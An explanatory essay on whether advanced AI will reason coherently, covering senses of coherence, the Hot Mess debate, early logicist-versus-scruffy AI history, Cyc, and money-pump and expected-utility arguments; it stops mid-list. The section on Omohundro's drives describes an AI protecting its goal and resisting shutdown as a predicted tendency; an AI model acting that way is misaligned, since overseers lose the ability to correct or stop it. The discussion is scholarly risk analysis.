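# Will machine intelligence reason coherently? The dispute, and what coherent reasoning should mean

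## What the dispute is about, and what people mean by coherence

Researchers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a very capable machine will reason coherently. Some expect its beliefs and choices to be consistent and its aims to stay fixed. Others expect it to remain about as inconsistent as people are, or to become more so. They care mostly because the answer affects how such a machine could go wrong. A machine with one stable but bad aim poses a different danger from one whose actions undermine each other. Much of the disagreement is about the word "coherent", which people use in several senses.

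Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, and it says yes. An hour later the user asks whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and it says yes again. The assistant also takes on a programming task that would take an engineer a day. It moves a firm's billing records to a new database, finds that a test now fails, traces the failure to a change it made two hours earlier, and fixes the problem. Someone who saw only the answers about rivers would say the assistant doesn't reason coherently, while someone who saw only the programming, where hundreds of steps had to fit together, would probably say it does.

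Such an assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting one fragment at a time. Assistants commonly pick each fragment partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make one largely through training by reward (reinforcement learning), in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. What gets scored matters for coherence. A test of whether the billing software works rewards steps that fit together, but a grader who scores one answer at a time never compares answers from separate conversations.

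Much of the dispute is about machines more capable than present assistants. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ. A superintelligence would do that work far better than people.

### Four senses of coherence

A reasoner has belief coherence if its beliefs do not contradict one another and its degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. For instance, the probabilities it gives to a statement and to the statement's denial must add up to one, so a person who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent and the chance of a dry day at 50 per cent is incoherent. A coherent reasoner also never thinks it more likely that two statements are both true than that either one is.

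Preference coherence means that the choices of an agent (anything that acts to bring something about) fit one consistent ranking of the options, so that the agent does not defeat its own aims. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup has no such ranking, because whichever dish goes at the top, the diner likes another one better. A consistent ranking may still be long and peculiar.

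A chain of reasoning has inferential coherence when each step follows from earlier ones, and the conclusion and the action fit the steps. A traveller might work out that the last train leaves at 10.40 and that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes, and then set off at 10.30. The traveller has reasoned well, but the action does not fit the reasoning.

Goal persistence means pursuing the same goal over time and across contexts, as a person does when they keep saving for a house through six years and two job changes. For machines, it also matters whether copies pursue the same goal, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once.

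A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A thermostat can hold one temperature for decades without reasoning at all. A bookmaker may quote odds that obey every rule of probability and still have circular preferences among three job offers. A lifelong campaigner can serve a single cause because of beliefs that contradict each other. The assistant lacks belief coherence about rivers but shows a good deal of inferential coherence on the billing records. Its goal persistence is harder to judge, because it kept to the task for hours, but the user set that task and the next user will set a different one.

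None of the four properties is the same as being right. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a post prompted by widespread confusion about what coherence means for agents, starts with a simpler example, a short program that computes the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The program's cache stores answers it has already worked out. If the cache holds 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, its entries cohere, because each one from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two. The entries 2, 2, 4, 6, 10 cohere just as well, but for a program that starts from 1 and 1, they are all wrong. Checking the entries against each other would reveal a stray 7, but not that the first two numbers were wrong. Likewise, in the rivers example, at least one of two contradictory answers must be false, but two consistent answers could still both be false.

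People also differ on how strict a standard of coherence to use. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* calls an agent strongly coherent if it behaves as if it were maximising one objective. It argues that humans and other animals are not like this, and that deep learning (the method behind language models) seems unlikely to produce such agents. A reader could accept all of that and still expect a capable machine to avoid flat contradictions and to finish what it starts.

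### Why "optimism" misleads

An optimist about coherence expects capable machines to reason coherently, and a pessimist doubts it. This differs from the ordinary use of "AI optimist" for someone who expects AI to turn out well. Either view about coherence is compatible with hope or fear about AI, because coherence makes a machine better at whatever it is doing, including things nobody wanted.

Four writers show how the two questions combine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks this kind of scenario contradicts itself. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, set out his own worry in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a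 post from the early days of GPT-4 in which he distinguished the danger of unreliable software from the danger of superintelligence.

| Holder | Expects coherence? | Attitude | Position in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Fears it | A machine competent enough to matter will pursue its ends consistently, and they will probably not be ends that people wanted. |
| Loosemore | Yes | Takes comfort from it | A machine that reasons coherently would notice when a harmful goal conflicts with what its makers plainly meant. |
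| Sohl-Dickstein | No | Less afraid of a machine pursuing one wrong goal | Smarter machines will tend to be more inconsistent and self-sabotaging, which makes the steady pursuit of a wrong goal less likely. |
| Marcus | No, for language models | Fears unreliable machines | "Mediocre AI that is unreliable" can do serious harm once many people use it and it has wide access to the world. |

"Expects coherence" covers a range of confidence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructed the reasoning behind the first row and defended a version of it. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The "force" in her title is weaker than a guarantee, since it can be small or meet resistance.

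Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance is also narrower than it may sound. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI systems will fail by pursuing goals that nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. They warned that failures of the second kind could resemble industrial accidents and still do serious harm. After Jakub brought the theory to the Effective Altruism Forum in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader replied that an incoherent AGI would make alignment (getting a machine to do what people intend) even harder. Another agreed, and asked sarcastically what could go wrong with an extremely powerful machine full of conflicting goals.

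Marcus belongs in the last row, with the qualification that his doubts about reasoning concern language models and leave open what he would expect of a machine built on other principles. In a 2025 *New York Times* essay, which the blog Simanaitis Says (2025) quotes, he wrote that language models will "continue to stumble into problems around truth, hallucinations and reasoning", and that even much larger ones do not fully understand the concepts they handle. His fear does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, he described the chatbots of the time as unreliable tools that give an illusion of great versatility, and said the change in society was that everybody was using them.

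### The call to separate the senses

The meaning of "incoherence" became a subject of dispute in February 2026, after Hägele and colleagues published measurements of error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong (a forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk), RobertM objected that this quantity has little to do with what English speakers mean by incoherence. The objection has merit, because a model that almost never errs could still score as very incoherent if its few errors were scattered, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent.

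In a reply under RobertM's post, one of the study's authors accepted that the name had caused confusion and suggested a more exact one, "cross-sample error-consistency". The author also listed two other things that people might reasonably call coherence and that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the study also counted together errors that have different causes and need different remedies, and that these should be separated.

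Another participant in the discussion under RobertM's post also thought the critics were mixing up senses of coherence, and distinguished two. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together at all. On this account, Google has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is obviously more capable. Similarly, a student who learns the theorems in a textbook superficially can now solve the exercises, but the new knowledge connects poorly with everything else the student knows, so mathematical ability rises while relative coherence falls. The commenter added that an agent with low relative coherence can still be dangerous to others. A nematode worm may have more relative coherence than a human, but a young civilisation of orcas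 would be much safer living next to nematodes than next to humans.

A reply in the same discussion found a similar mixture in Sohl-Dickstein's original essay, which had asked people to judge the coherence of various animals, machines and organisations. The essay explained the idea through three questions:

- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimise a single fixed utility function, that is, one unchanging score for outcomes?
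- How well does the behaviour match a self-consistent set of goals?
- How far is the entity from being a hot mess of self-undermining behaviour?

The reply argued that the first two questions bring to mind something with one simple, well-defined goal, which would explain why people rate a thermostat as more coherent than Google. The last question is about whether the parts of an agent work against each other, as they do in a person who keeps making the same commitment and abandoning it. An agent with many convoluted aims could have parts that work together very well, and so do well on the last question and badly on the first. All three questions concern goals and behaviour, not whether the entity's beliefs are consistent or its reasoning is valid, so someone could answer all of them about the assistant without learning that it had contradicted itself about the Nile.

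The participant who had proposed the two names agreed, and called for a monograph listing the different properties that someone might call coherence. It would establish which are equivalent, which merely tend to occur together and which are independent, and give them good names. It would also examine which of them grow or shrink as a system becomes more capable, both near human level and far beyond it, and which belong in an argument about catastrophic risk from AI. The participant is almost certainly the LessWrong user Kaarel, whose other comments have the same lower-case style and a similarly high estimate of the danger. Kaarel makes a closely related distinction in those comments, saying that capable agents commonly resist threats to their lives and want resources, but that whether they come to have one consistent set of preferences is a different question.

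One respondent to the call was partly sceptical, supporting an inquiry into the first three tasks (listing the properties, relating them and naming them) but doubting that the results would justify a whole monograph. The various things called coherence might turn out to have no deep connection, and the word "capability" might need the same analysis before anyone could say what increases with it. Another commenter gave a reason to take the concern about "capability" seriously by imagining a system that improves at problems in every field without improving at breaking an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. Such a system could outdo most people at most tasks and still be unable to keep a long piece of new work coherent. Whether coherence rises with capability would then depend on which capability one measured. The commenter thought this made little practical difference, because AI companies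 are trying to build systems that can keep their work coherent over a long stretch.

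## The early dispute over logic and consistency in artificial intelligence

Long before there were language models, people argued about whether an intelligent machine has to be consistent. These early arguments were about beliefs and inferences, and hardly touched on goals.

The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing discussed a related question in a talk to the London Mathematical Society, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). He was answering an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. Mathematicians had proved that for certain logical systems no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. According to the objection, a machine would therefore sometimes fail to answer, whereas a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually decide. Turing replied that the machine could be made to give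 an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Human mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people overlook these mistakes and give them another chance. He asked for the same "fair play" for machines, and concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems, he argued, do not limit how much intelligence a machine could show if it made no claim to infallibility.

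A machine can be fallible and still consistent, so Turing's remark doesn't show that an intelligent machine must contradict itself. But a machine that is allowed to guess will sometimes hold a false belief that contradicts a true one, and it needs a way to keep reasoning when that happens. The best-known early plan for giving machines common sense made this difficult.

### Facts as sentences, action by deduction

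In 1958, John McCarthy's "Programs with Common Sense" proposed a program that would store what it knew as sentences in a formal logic and decide what to do by deduction. His example was a trip to the airport. The program starts with the premises that it is at its desk, the desk and the car are at home, home and the airport are in the same county, one can walk between places at home, and one can drive between places in the county. Its goal is to be at the airport. It proves from the premises that walking to the car and then driving will achieve the goal, so it sets off for the car.

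Such a program was attractive because anyone could teach it by adding a sentence, without rewriting its code, and a fact entered for one purpose would be available for every other. McCarthy did not think intelligence was only deduction. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, an answer to two critics of AI, McCarthy (1986) recalled that the 1958 paper had allowed for other kinds of processing, provided logical reasoning controlled them. He also said the research programme had looked difficult to him from the start.

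One difficulty was contradiction. In classical logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove anything at all. Suppose that the assistant with the inconsistent views on rivers stored them as sentences:

1. The Nile is longer than the Amazon. (P)
2. The Nile is not longer than the Amazon. (Not-P)
3. Either the Nile is longer than the Amazon or this customer owes a million pounds. (P or Q. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.)
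4. This customer owes a million pounds. (Q. This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first part of line 3 and leaves the second.)

The proof used no facts about the customer, so the same four lines would prove any other claim, including that the customer owes nothing. This is especially bad for a program that acts on what it can prove, because it can now prove that any action will get it to the airport. In practice its search might never find such a proof, but the logic allows it. Logicians have designed weaker logics, called paraconsistent logics, that block the proof, usually by rejecting its last step. Rejecting that step means giving up an inference people use all the time, for instance when they fail to find their keys in one of two possible places and conclude that they must be in the other.

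### Minsky's objection

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that demanding consistency was a mistake. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) proposed that people think with "frames", structures that hold what one expects of a familiar kind of thing or situation, and that they tolerate imperfect matches. The paper quotes a description of such a system, which would accept a three-legged cow as a cow if the rest of the animal fitted well enough. Its platypus frame would copy the mammal frame but cancel the part about live birth. Minsky argued against logic in the last section, which he called "a sort of appendix".

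Much of that section is about knowing which conclusions to draw. A machine told not to cross the road if a car is coming can't wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there usually isn't one. A person looks both ways, sees no car and crosses. Minsky pointed out that a programmer could get this behaviour in PLANNER, an AI programming language of the time, by having the program try for a limited time to prove that a car *is* coming and cross if it failed. A system of pure logic had no equivalent method, and the more facts it had about blind driveways and racing cars, the less practical it became to prove that no car was coming.

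Minsky also complained about what he called monotonicity. In the logics then in use, adding an axiom never removes a theorem, so there is no direct way to tell the system not to draw a particular conclusion. For example, it is plausible that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. Applying this rule a few times is harmless, but applying it without limit leads to the conclusion that everything is near everything else. People stop after a few steps, and he wanted machines that could learn when to stop.

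Minsky did not think consistency "necessary or even desirable" in an intelligent system that is still developing. Nobody is completely consistent, he wrote, and what matters is how a thinker handles conflicts, learns from mistakes and avoids suspected trouble. He told of a famous mathematician who, when warned that one more logical step would lead his proof into paradox, replied that he would not take that step. Others used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are superior to machines, but Minsky read it as showing that enforcing consistency imposes limits.

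Minsky seems right that consistency is not necessary, at least if people count as intelligent, but his claim that it isn't desirable needs more support than he gave it. He argued that consistent systems are likely to be too weak, because useful ideas such as nearness have no satisfactory axioms. That is a good reason to use an idea without waiting for consistency, but it doesn't make contradictions useful. The mathematician could avoid the dangerous step only because someone had noticed where it led, and a thinker has to detect conflicts before learning from them. Minsky also conceded that people need and use something like deduction, though he expected it to emerge from the machinery for matching frames to situations.

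### Withdrawing a conclusion

The logicists, who wanted to base AI on logic, responded to the complaint about monotonicity by developing non-monotonic logics from the late 1970s. In these logics, a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. In the standard example, learning that a bird is a penguin removes the conclusion that it can fly.

Suppose a program is given the rules that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins don't fly. If it is then given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, it can prove both that Tweety flies and that Tweety doesn't, and from that contradiction it can prove anything. Its makers could change the first rule to "all birds except penguins fly", but they would also have to exclude ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings. Worse, the program would have to prove that a bird was none of these before concluding that it flies, much as Minsky's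 pedestrian would have to prove that the road was empty.

McCarthy's method, circumscription, uses a general term for exceptions:

- If x is a bird and x is not abnormal, then x flies.
- If x is a penguin, then x is a bird.
- If x is a penguin, then x does not fly.

The program also assumes that no more things are abnormal than the facts require. If it is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, so it concludes that Tweety flies. If it is then given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the third rule implies that Tweety doesn't fly. A normal bird would fly, so Tweety must be abnormal, and the program drops its earlier conclusion without ever holding a contradiction.

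The logicists gave up monotonicity and kept consistency. This answered one of Minsky's complaints, but it didn't help a program whose makers had entered as facts both that Tweety flies and that Tweety doesn't, because neither statement was a default assumption that could be withdrawn.

Assumptions can also conflict with each other. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, imagined that someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. A program that assumes things stay as they are unless something changes them should conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But the facts equally fit a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story contains one exception to the assumption that things stay as they are, and nothing in the logic favored the sensible one. McCarthy reported in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*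 (1986) that his group had already produced two formalisms that solved this problem by giving earlier events suitable priority. He cheerfully expected McDermott to come up with more problems, perhaps including one that would take years to solve.

### Neats and scruffies

By the 1980s researchers called the two camps the "neats" and the "scruffies". *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) describes the neats as emphasising deductive logic, and the scruffies as also using analogy, metaphor and reasoning from examples. The division was partly geographical. McCarthy, a neat, had left MIT to start a laboratory at Stanford, while Minsky, a scruffy, had stayed.

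Neats and scruffies also differed over what counted as success. Neats wanted a theory that stated exactly what followed from what, and that other people could check and reuse without the original program. Scruffies wanted a program that did something new, such as making sense of a story, even if they had no general account of why it worked. The scruffy standard suited the field's habits. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) observed that successful theoretical ideas in AI usually came embedded in programs, and that outsiders commonly complained that the field had no theory worthy of the name. Newell, one of the field's founders, dated the split between theorem-proving and problem-solving to 1965 and considered it still unresolved. He warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, and that framing it as two-sided issues usually oversimplifies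 the facts.

Neither camp had solved common sense. Minsky's later essay *Logical vs. Analogical* acknowledged that heuristic programs, which break a problem into simpler parts, had succeeded in technical specialities but had done less well with everyday problems.

### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott doesn't fit easily into either camp. He trained at MIT and taught at Yale, home of a well-known scruffy group, but became a logicist. In a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", he mocked fellow researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that it understood something. He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Logicists run the same risk when they write "bird" or "near" in an axiom. A decade later McDermott attacked logicism itself, and Reichgelt (1987), summarising the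 attack, listed him among those who had held that position.

*A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) starts from a manifesto that Patrick Hayes circulated in 1978. Hayes wanted an all-out effort to write down common-sense knowledge in logic, and hoped that researchers could study that knowledge without also building programs. McDermott saw that this depends on most reasoning being deduction. Deductive conclusions follow from the logical sentences alone, so researchers can judge the sentences without knowing what program will use them. In other kinds of reasoning, the conclusions also depend on how the reasoner works, so researchers cannot write down the knowledge first and leave the program for later.

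McDermott had come to think that most reasoning is not deduction. Someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is looking for the best of many possible explanations. Someone who makes a plan rarely proves that it will work. McDermott considered six defences of logicism, including non-monotonic logic, and found none good enough.

In his notes, McCarthy conceded that the inference from the soda cup involves more than deduction, but he held that deduction is an essential part of it. He thought that people do something very like proving that a plan will work within a simplified model of the situation, and use other kinds of reasoning to judge whether the model fits the world. He also thought logic was "the only game in town". He wrote that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that was not "just logic in disguise", and he bet that anyone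 who devised a new formalism for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models are arguably such a method, since they learn a good deal of common sense from text without anyone writing axioms, though they don't store their knowledge in a form that people can read and correct.

Others thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow, who had been a student of Minsky's, wrote *Searching Beyond Reason* with Stefik (Bobrow and Stefik, 1987), which compared McDermott to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes someone will find a flaw in the reasoning. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the critique and noted how much McDermott regretted giving up the attractions of logic. Israel (1987) defended the logicists in *On McDermott's First Critique*. He joked about the disillusioned logicist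 who becomes more hostile to logic than "the most illogical scruffie", but allowed that McDermott was too reasonable for that.

This exchange bears on consistency, though little of it was directly about the subject. If people mostly reason by guessing at explanations and trying plans they cannot prove will work, then many of their conclusions go beyond their evidence, and some will conflict even if the facts they started from were consistent.

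### Cyc and its microtheories

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project, the largest attempt to write down common sense. Copeland's *CYC* puts the project's initial budget at 50 million dollars and gives its goal as a database holding a significant part of what an ordinary twentieth-century Westerner knew. By the mid-1990s, Lenat (1995) was describing a million assertions of the kind people find too obvious to say.

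Cyc's facts and rules at first belonged to one "flat" world, in which every statement had to be consistent with every other. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalled that this consistency became harder to maintain as the database grew. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, his team divided it into hundreds of contexts, or microtheories, each with a list of assumptions and a set of statements that held under them. A context for the novel *Dracula* can contain real vampires and otherwise share nearly everything with nineteenth-century Europe, while the context for actual history contains no vampires. *Microtheories*, a short account of the approach, explains that a system can also hold an everyday theory of physics and a more formal one that disagrees with it, and use each where it is suitable.

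This arrangement prevents the proof about the customer's debt. If "the Nile is longer" and "the Nile is not longer" belong to different microtheories, a program reasoning inside one of them can never use both as premises. The idea owed a lot to the neats. Another piece called *Microtheories* traces it to McCarthy, who had proposed logical contexts as a way to keep both P and not-P available, but never at the same time. It adds that Cyc, with millions of facts about everyday life, could not be expected to be consistent as a whole, so the goal was consistency within each context.

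The division into contexts caused problems. A program often needed a fact from another context, but importing one took so much computation that Cyc allowed it only in trivial cases. The team also found it hard to decide which context a statement belonged in. Cyc could also miss obvious conclusions. If one context held "if P, then Q" and another held P, a query about Q from a third context might get no answer, because one of the two premises could not be imported. By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts. Lenat judged the first version inadequate and proposed placing each statement along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic, so that determining where a statement held would take less computation.

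Cyc is a single project, but it took the logicists' programme further than any other had, and its experience supports part of each side's argument. Its builders could not keep a system meant to know most of what people know entirely consistent, and it became more workable when they stopped trying. They still insisted on consistency within each microtheory, because deductions there would not be worth believing without it. They gave up consistency across the whole system because it was too hard to maintain. That is a weaker reason than Minsky's, and it leaves open whether a machine with far more computing power could maintain such consistency.

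## The view that competence forces a machine to be coherent

Cyc's builders stopped trying to keep the whole system consistent because it took too much effort. Other writers expect a sufficiently capable machine to make that kind of effort, at least to keep its choices consistent, because inconsistency would do it more harm. They argue that an agent whose choices are inconsistent will give away things it values, and that a competent agent will find these losses and stop them. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applied this argument to AI, and Yudkowsky became its best-known defender.

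### Losing money by trading in circles

Suppose an agent holds A. It prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and it will pay $1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. A trader offers B in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers C for B and $1, and finally A for C and $1. After three swaps the agent holds A again and has $3 less, and its preferences would lead it to accept the same trades again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

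The agent can lose in the same way without a trader. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person would keep driving from city to city, using up time and energy without ever being better off.

Inconsistent exchange rates have the same effect. In the 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagined that Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another for 3 apples. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, so she ends with 1 orange and only 5 apples. Yudkowsky calls her trades a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. In this case, she would have done better by keeping her fruit.

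The corresponding argument about beliefs uses bets. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. It therefore values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't at 60 cents too. The agent buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities had added up to 0.8, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collected $1. The agent can avoid a guaranteed loss both as a buyer and as a seller only if its probabilities add up to one. Yudkowsky admits that nobody sensible buys and sells bets at the same price. He treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument, in which the agent only has to prefer more apples to fewer.

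His hardest example is adapted from the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Each choice looks reasonable, but no way of valuing the money fits both. If $0 is worth 0, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth u, the first preference requires 0.9u to be less than 1, so u must be below 10/9, but the second requires 0.45u to be more than 0.5, so u must be above 10/9.

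Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump with a switch and a coin. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets a certain $1 million when the switch is at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million when it is at B. The switch starts at A. Before the flip, the player has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the player prefers the certain $1 million to the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

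A player could avoid this by deciding before the flip to leave the switch alone afterwards. The player would then keep the odd preferences without losing two pennies for nothing. Defenders of the argument can reply that sticking to the plan means later acting against a preference, but the example does suggest that a player can avoid a loss without changing the preferences.

### What the theorem proves

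The best-known theorem in this area is due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four assumptions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
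- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of C is small enough, and prefers the certain B when the chance of C is large enough.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A or some third thing to a gamble that yields B or the same third thing at the same odds.

Given these axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes 1 to n, that is

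p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where p is the probability of an outcome and u is its utility. The axioms fix the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit, much as with a temperature scale. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything. It only has to choose as if it did.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the argument's most influential critic, describes the theorem as a way to compress a description. To record how an agent chooses among ten outcomes, one could list its choice from each of the 45 pairs, but if its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, so no list could cover them, but if the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, ten numbers are enough, and those numbers can take any values.

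The theorem starts from the axioms and doesn't involve losses. Money pumps are separate arguments, meant to show that breaking an axiom leads to losses. Defenders often complain that critics attack von Neumann and Morgenstern when Yudkowsky's essay never mentions them. He thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, a rule for acting on observations either matches what someone would do by starting with some probabilities and updating them correctly, or does worse than a rule that does match. Yudkowsky admits he can't reduce this theorem to a simple demonstration. In a footnote, he describes his own examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He is persuaded because many different theorems point to the same structure, and no rival to expected utility has anything similar.

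### From the theorem to a prediction

Predicting that real machines will be coherent also requires a cause that would make them so. Omohundro proposed several. In a market, agents take money from others by exploiting their irrational habits, so those who correct their habits keep their money. Natural selection works similarly when one species exploits another's mistakes. But these pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself could look for every weakness it might ever have. Omohundro expected it to remove them all, if that did not take too many resources, and so to come close to behaving like an ideally rational economic agent.

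Omohundro thought this would happen to almost any sufficiently powerful system, whatever its goal or design. Suppose a robot's goal is to play chess. If it also plays checkers, it has to weigh one game against the other, so it is better off with a clear utility function. It will protect that function, because a future version of itself with a different goal would play less chess. It will also resist being switched off, because it could no longer play chess at all. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

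This argument needs an extra premise to get from coherent preferences to persistent goals. An agent could have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Tuesday. It will prevent the change only if it foresees it and judges it by Monday's preferences. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions. In a conflict, for instance, an agent might benefit from acquiring a taste for revenge and letting its opponents know.

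Yudkowsky's causal story relies more on training. In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he described an agent that trades five apples on Monday for something it trades for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. He argued that training that scores results will remove this habit and many others like it. No part of the training has to aim at overall consistency, because each correction makes some small part of the system fit better with the rest. He called the result an "imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure", by which he meant expected utility. He compared the effect of this structure to that of a laser, in which the photons all travel the same way although no mechanism directs every one of them. A supporter in a later discussion adds that AI companies look for programs that can do many different things,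 and that a general tendency to make plans fit together helps with nearly all of them.

The claim never required a machine to be perfectly coherent, which the 2017 essay already conceded usually takes too much computation. But Yudkowsky added that people may be unable to spot the mistakes of a machine much more capable than they are. A beginner at chess can be sure that a grandmaster's play is imperfect and still have no idea which moves are wrong. So people might as well treat the machine as coherent when predicting what it will do.

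### Does the theorem rule anything out?

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports a prediction about how a machine will behave. Suppose a robot lies on the ground and twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Such a function exists for any behaviour, so people cannot predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

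Whether an agent has fallen for a money pump depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home looks like a victim. If outcomes are whole histories, the tourist just prefers a history that includes a week in Paris. But then no series of trades can ever show that an agent is incoherent, because it may have wanted exactly that series. A useful standard has to be less strict than the snapshot one but still rule out some behavior, and the theorem doesn't specify where between the two it should fall.

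Shah later argued that the theorem contributes little to the case that AI is dangerous. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a deterministic universe where the machine can predict everything exactly. In that universe the machine has no use for lotteries, and nearly all that remains of the theorem is transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It would be very strange if that rule were enough to show that AI would end humanity.

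Grace replied that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while what matters is probability. Coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others without making any impossible. She also argued that a machine isn't coherent just because an outsider can make sense of its behaviour. She imagined an Assistant-Bot that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Someone could explain this by supposing that the bot likes agreeing to things. But if the bot actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

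She also compared two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars look the same from outside, but the second is much more likely to drive off eventually.

Grace expected a system that resolves its conflicts to usually end up close to where it began. If it treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and is much less likely to come to care strongly about some exact sequence of trades. A system that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it wastes effort, so resolving the conflict should also make it better at getting results. She concluded that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which could come from the agent correcting itself, its makers correcting it, or competition with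 more coherent agents.

She didn't claim to know how strong the force is, and noted that people still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. A summary page of which she was the main author, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists conditions for an agent to reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
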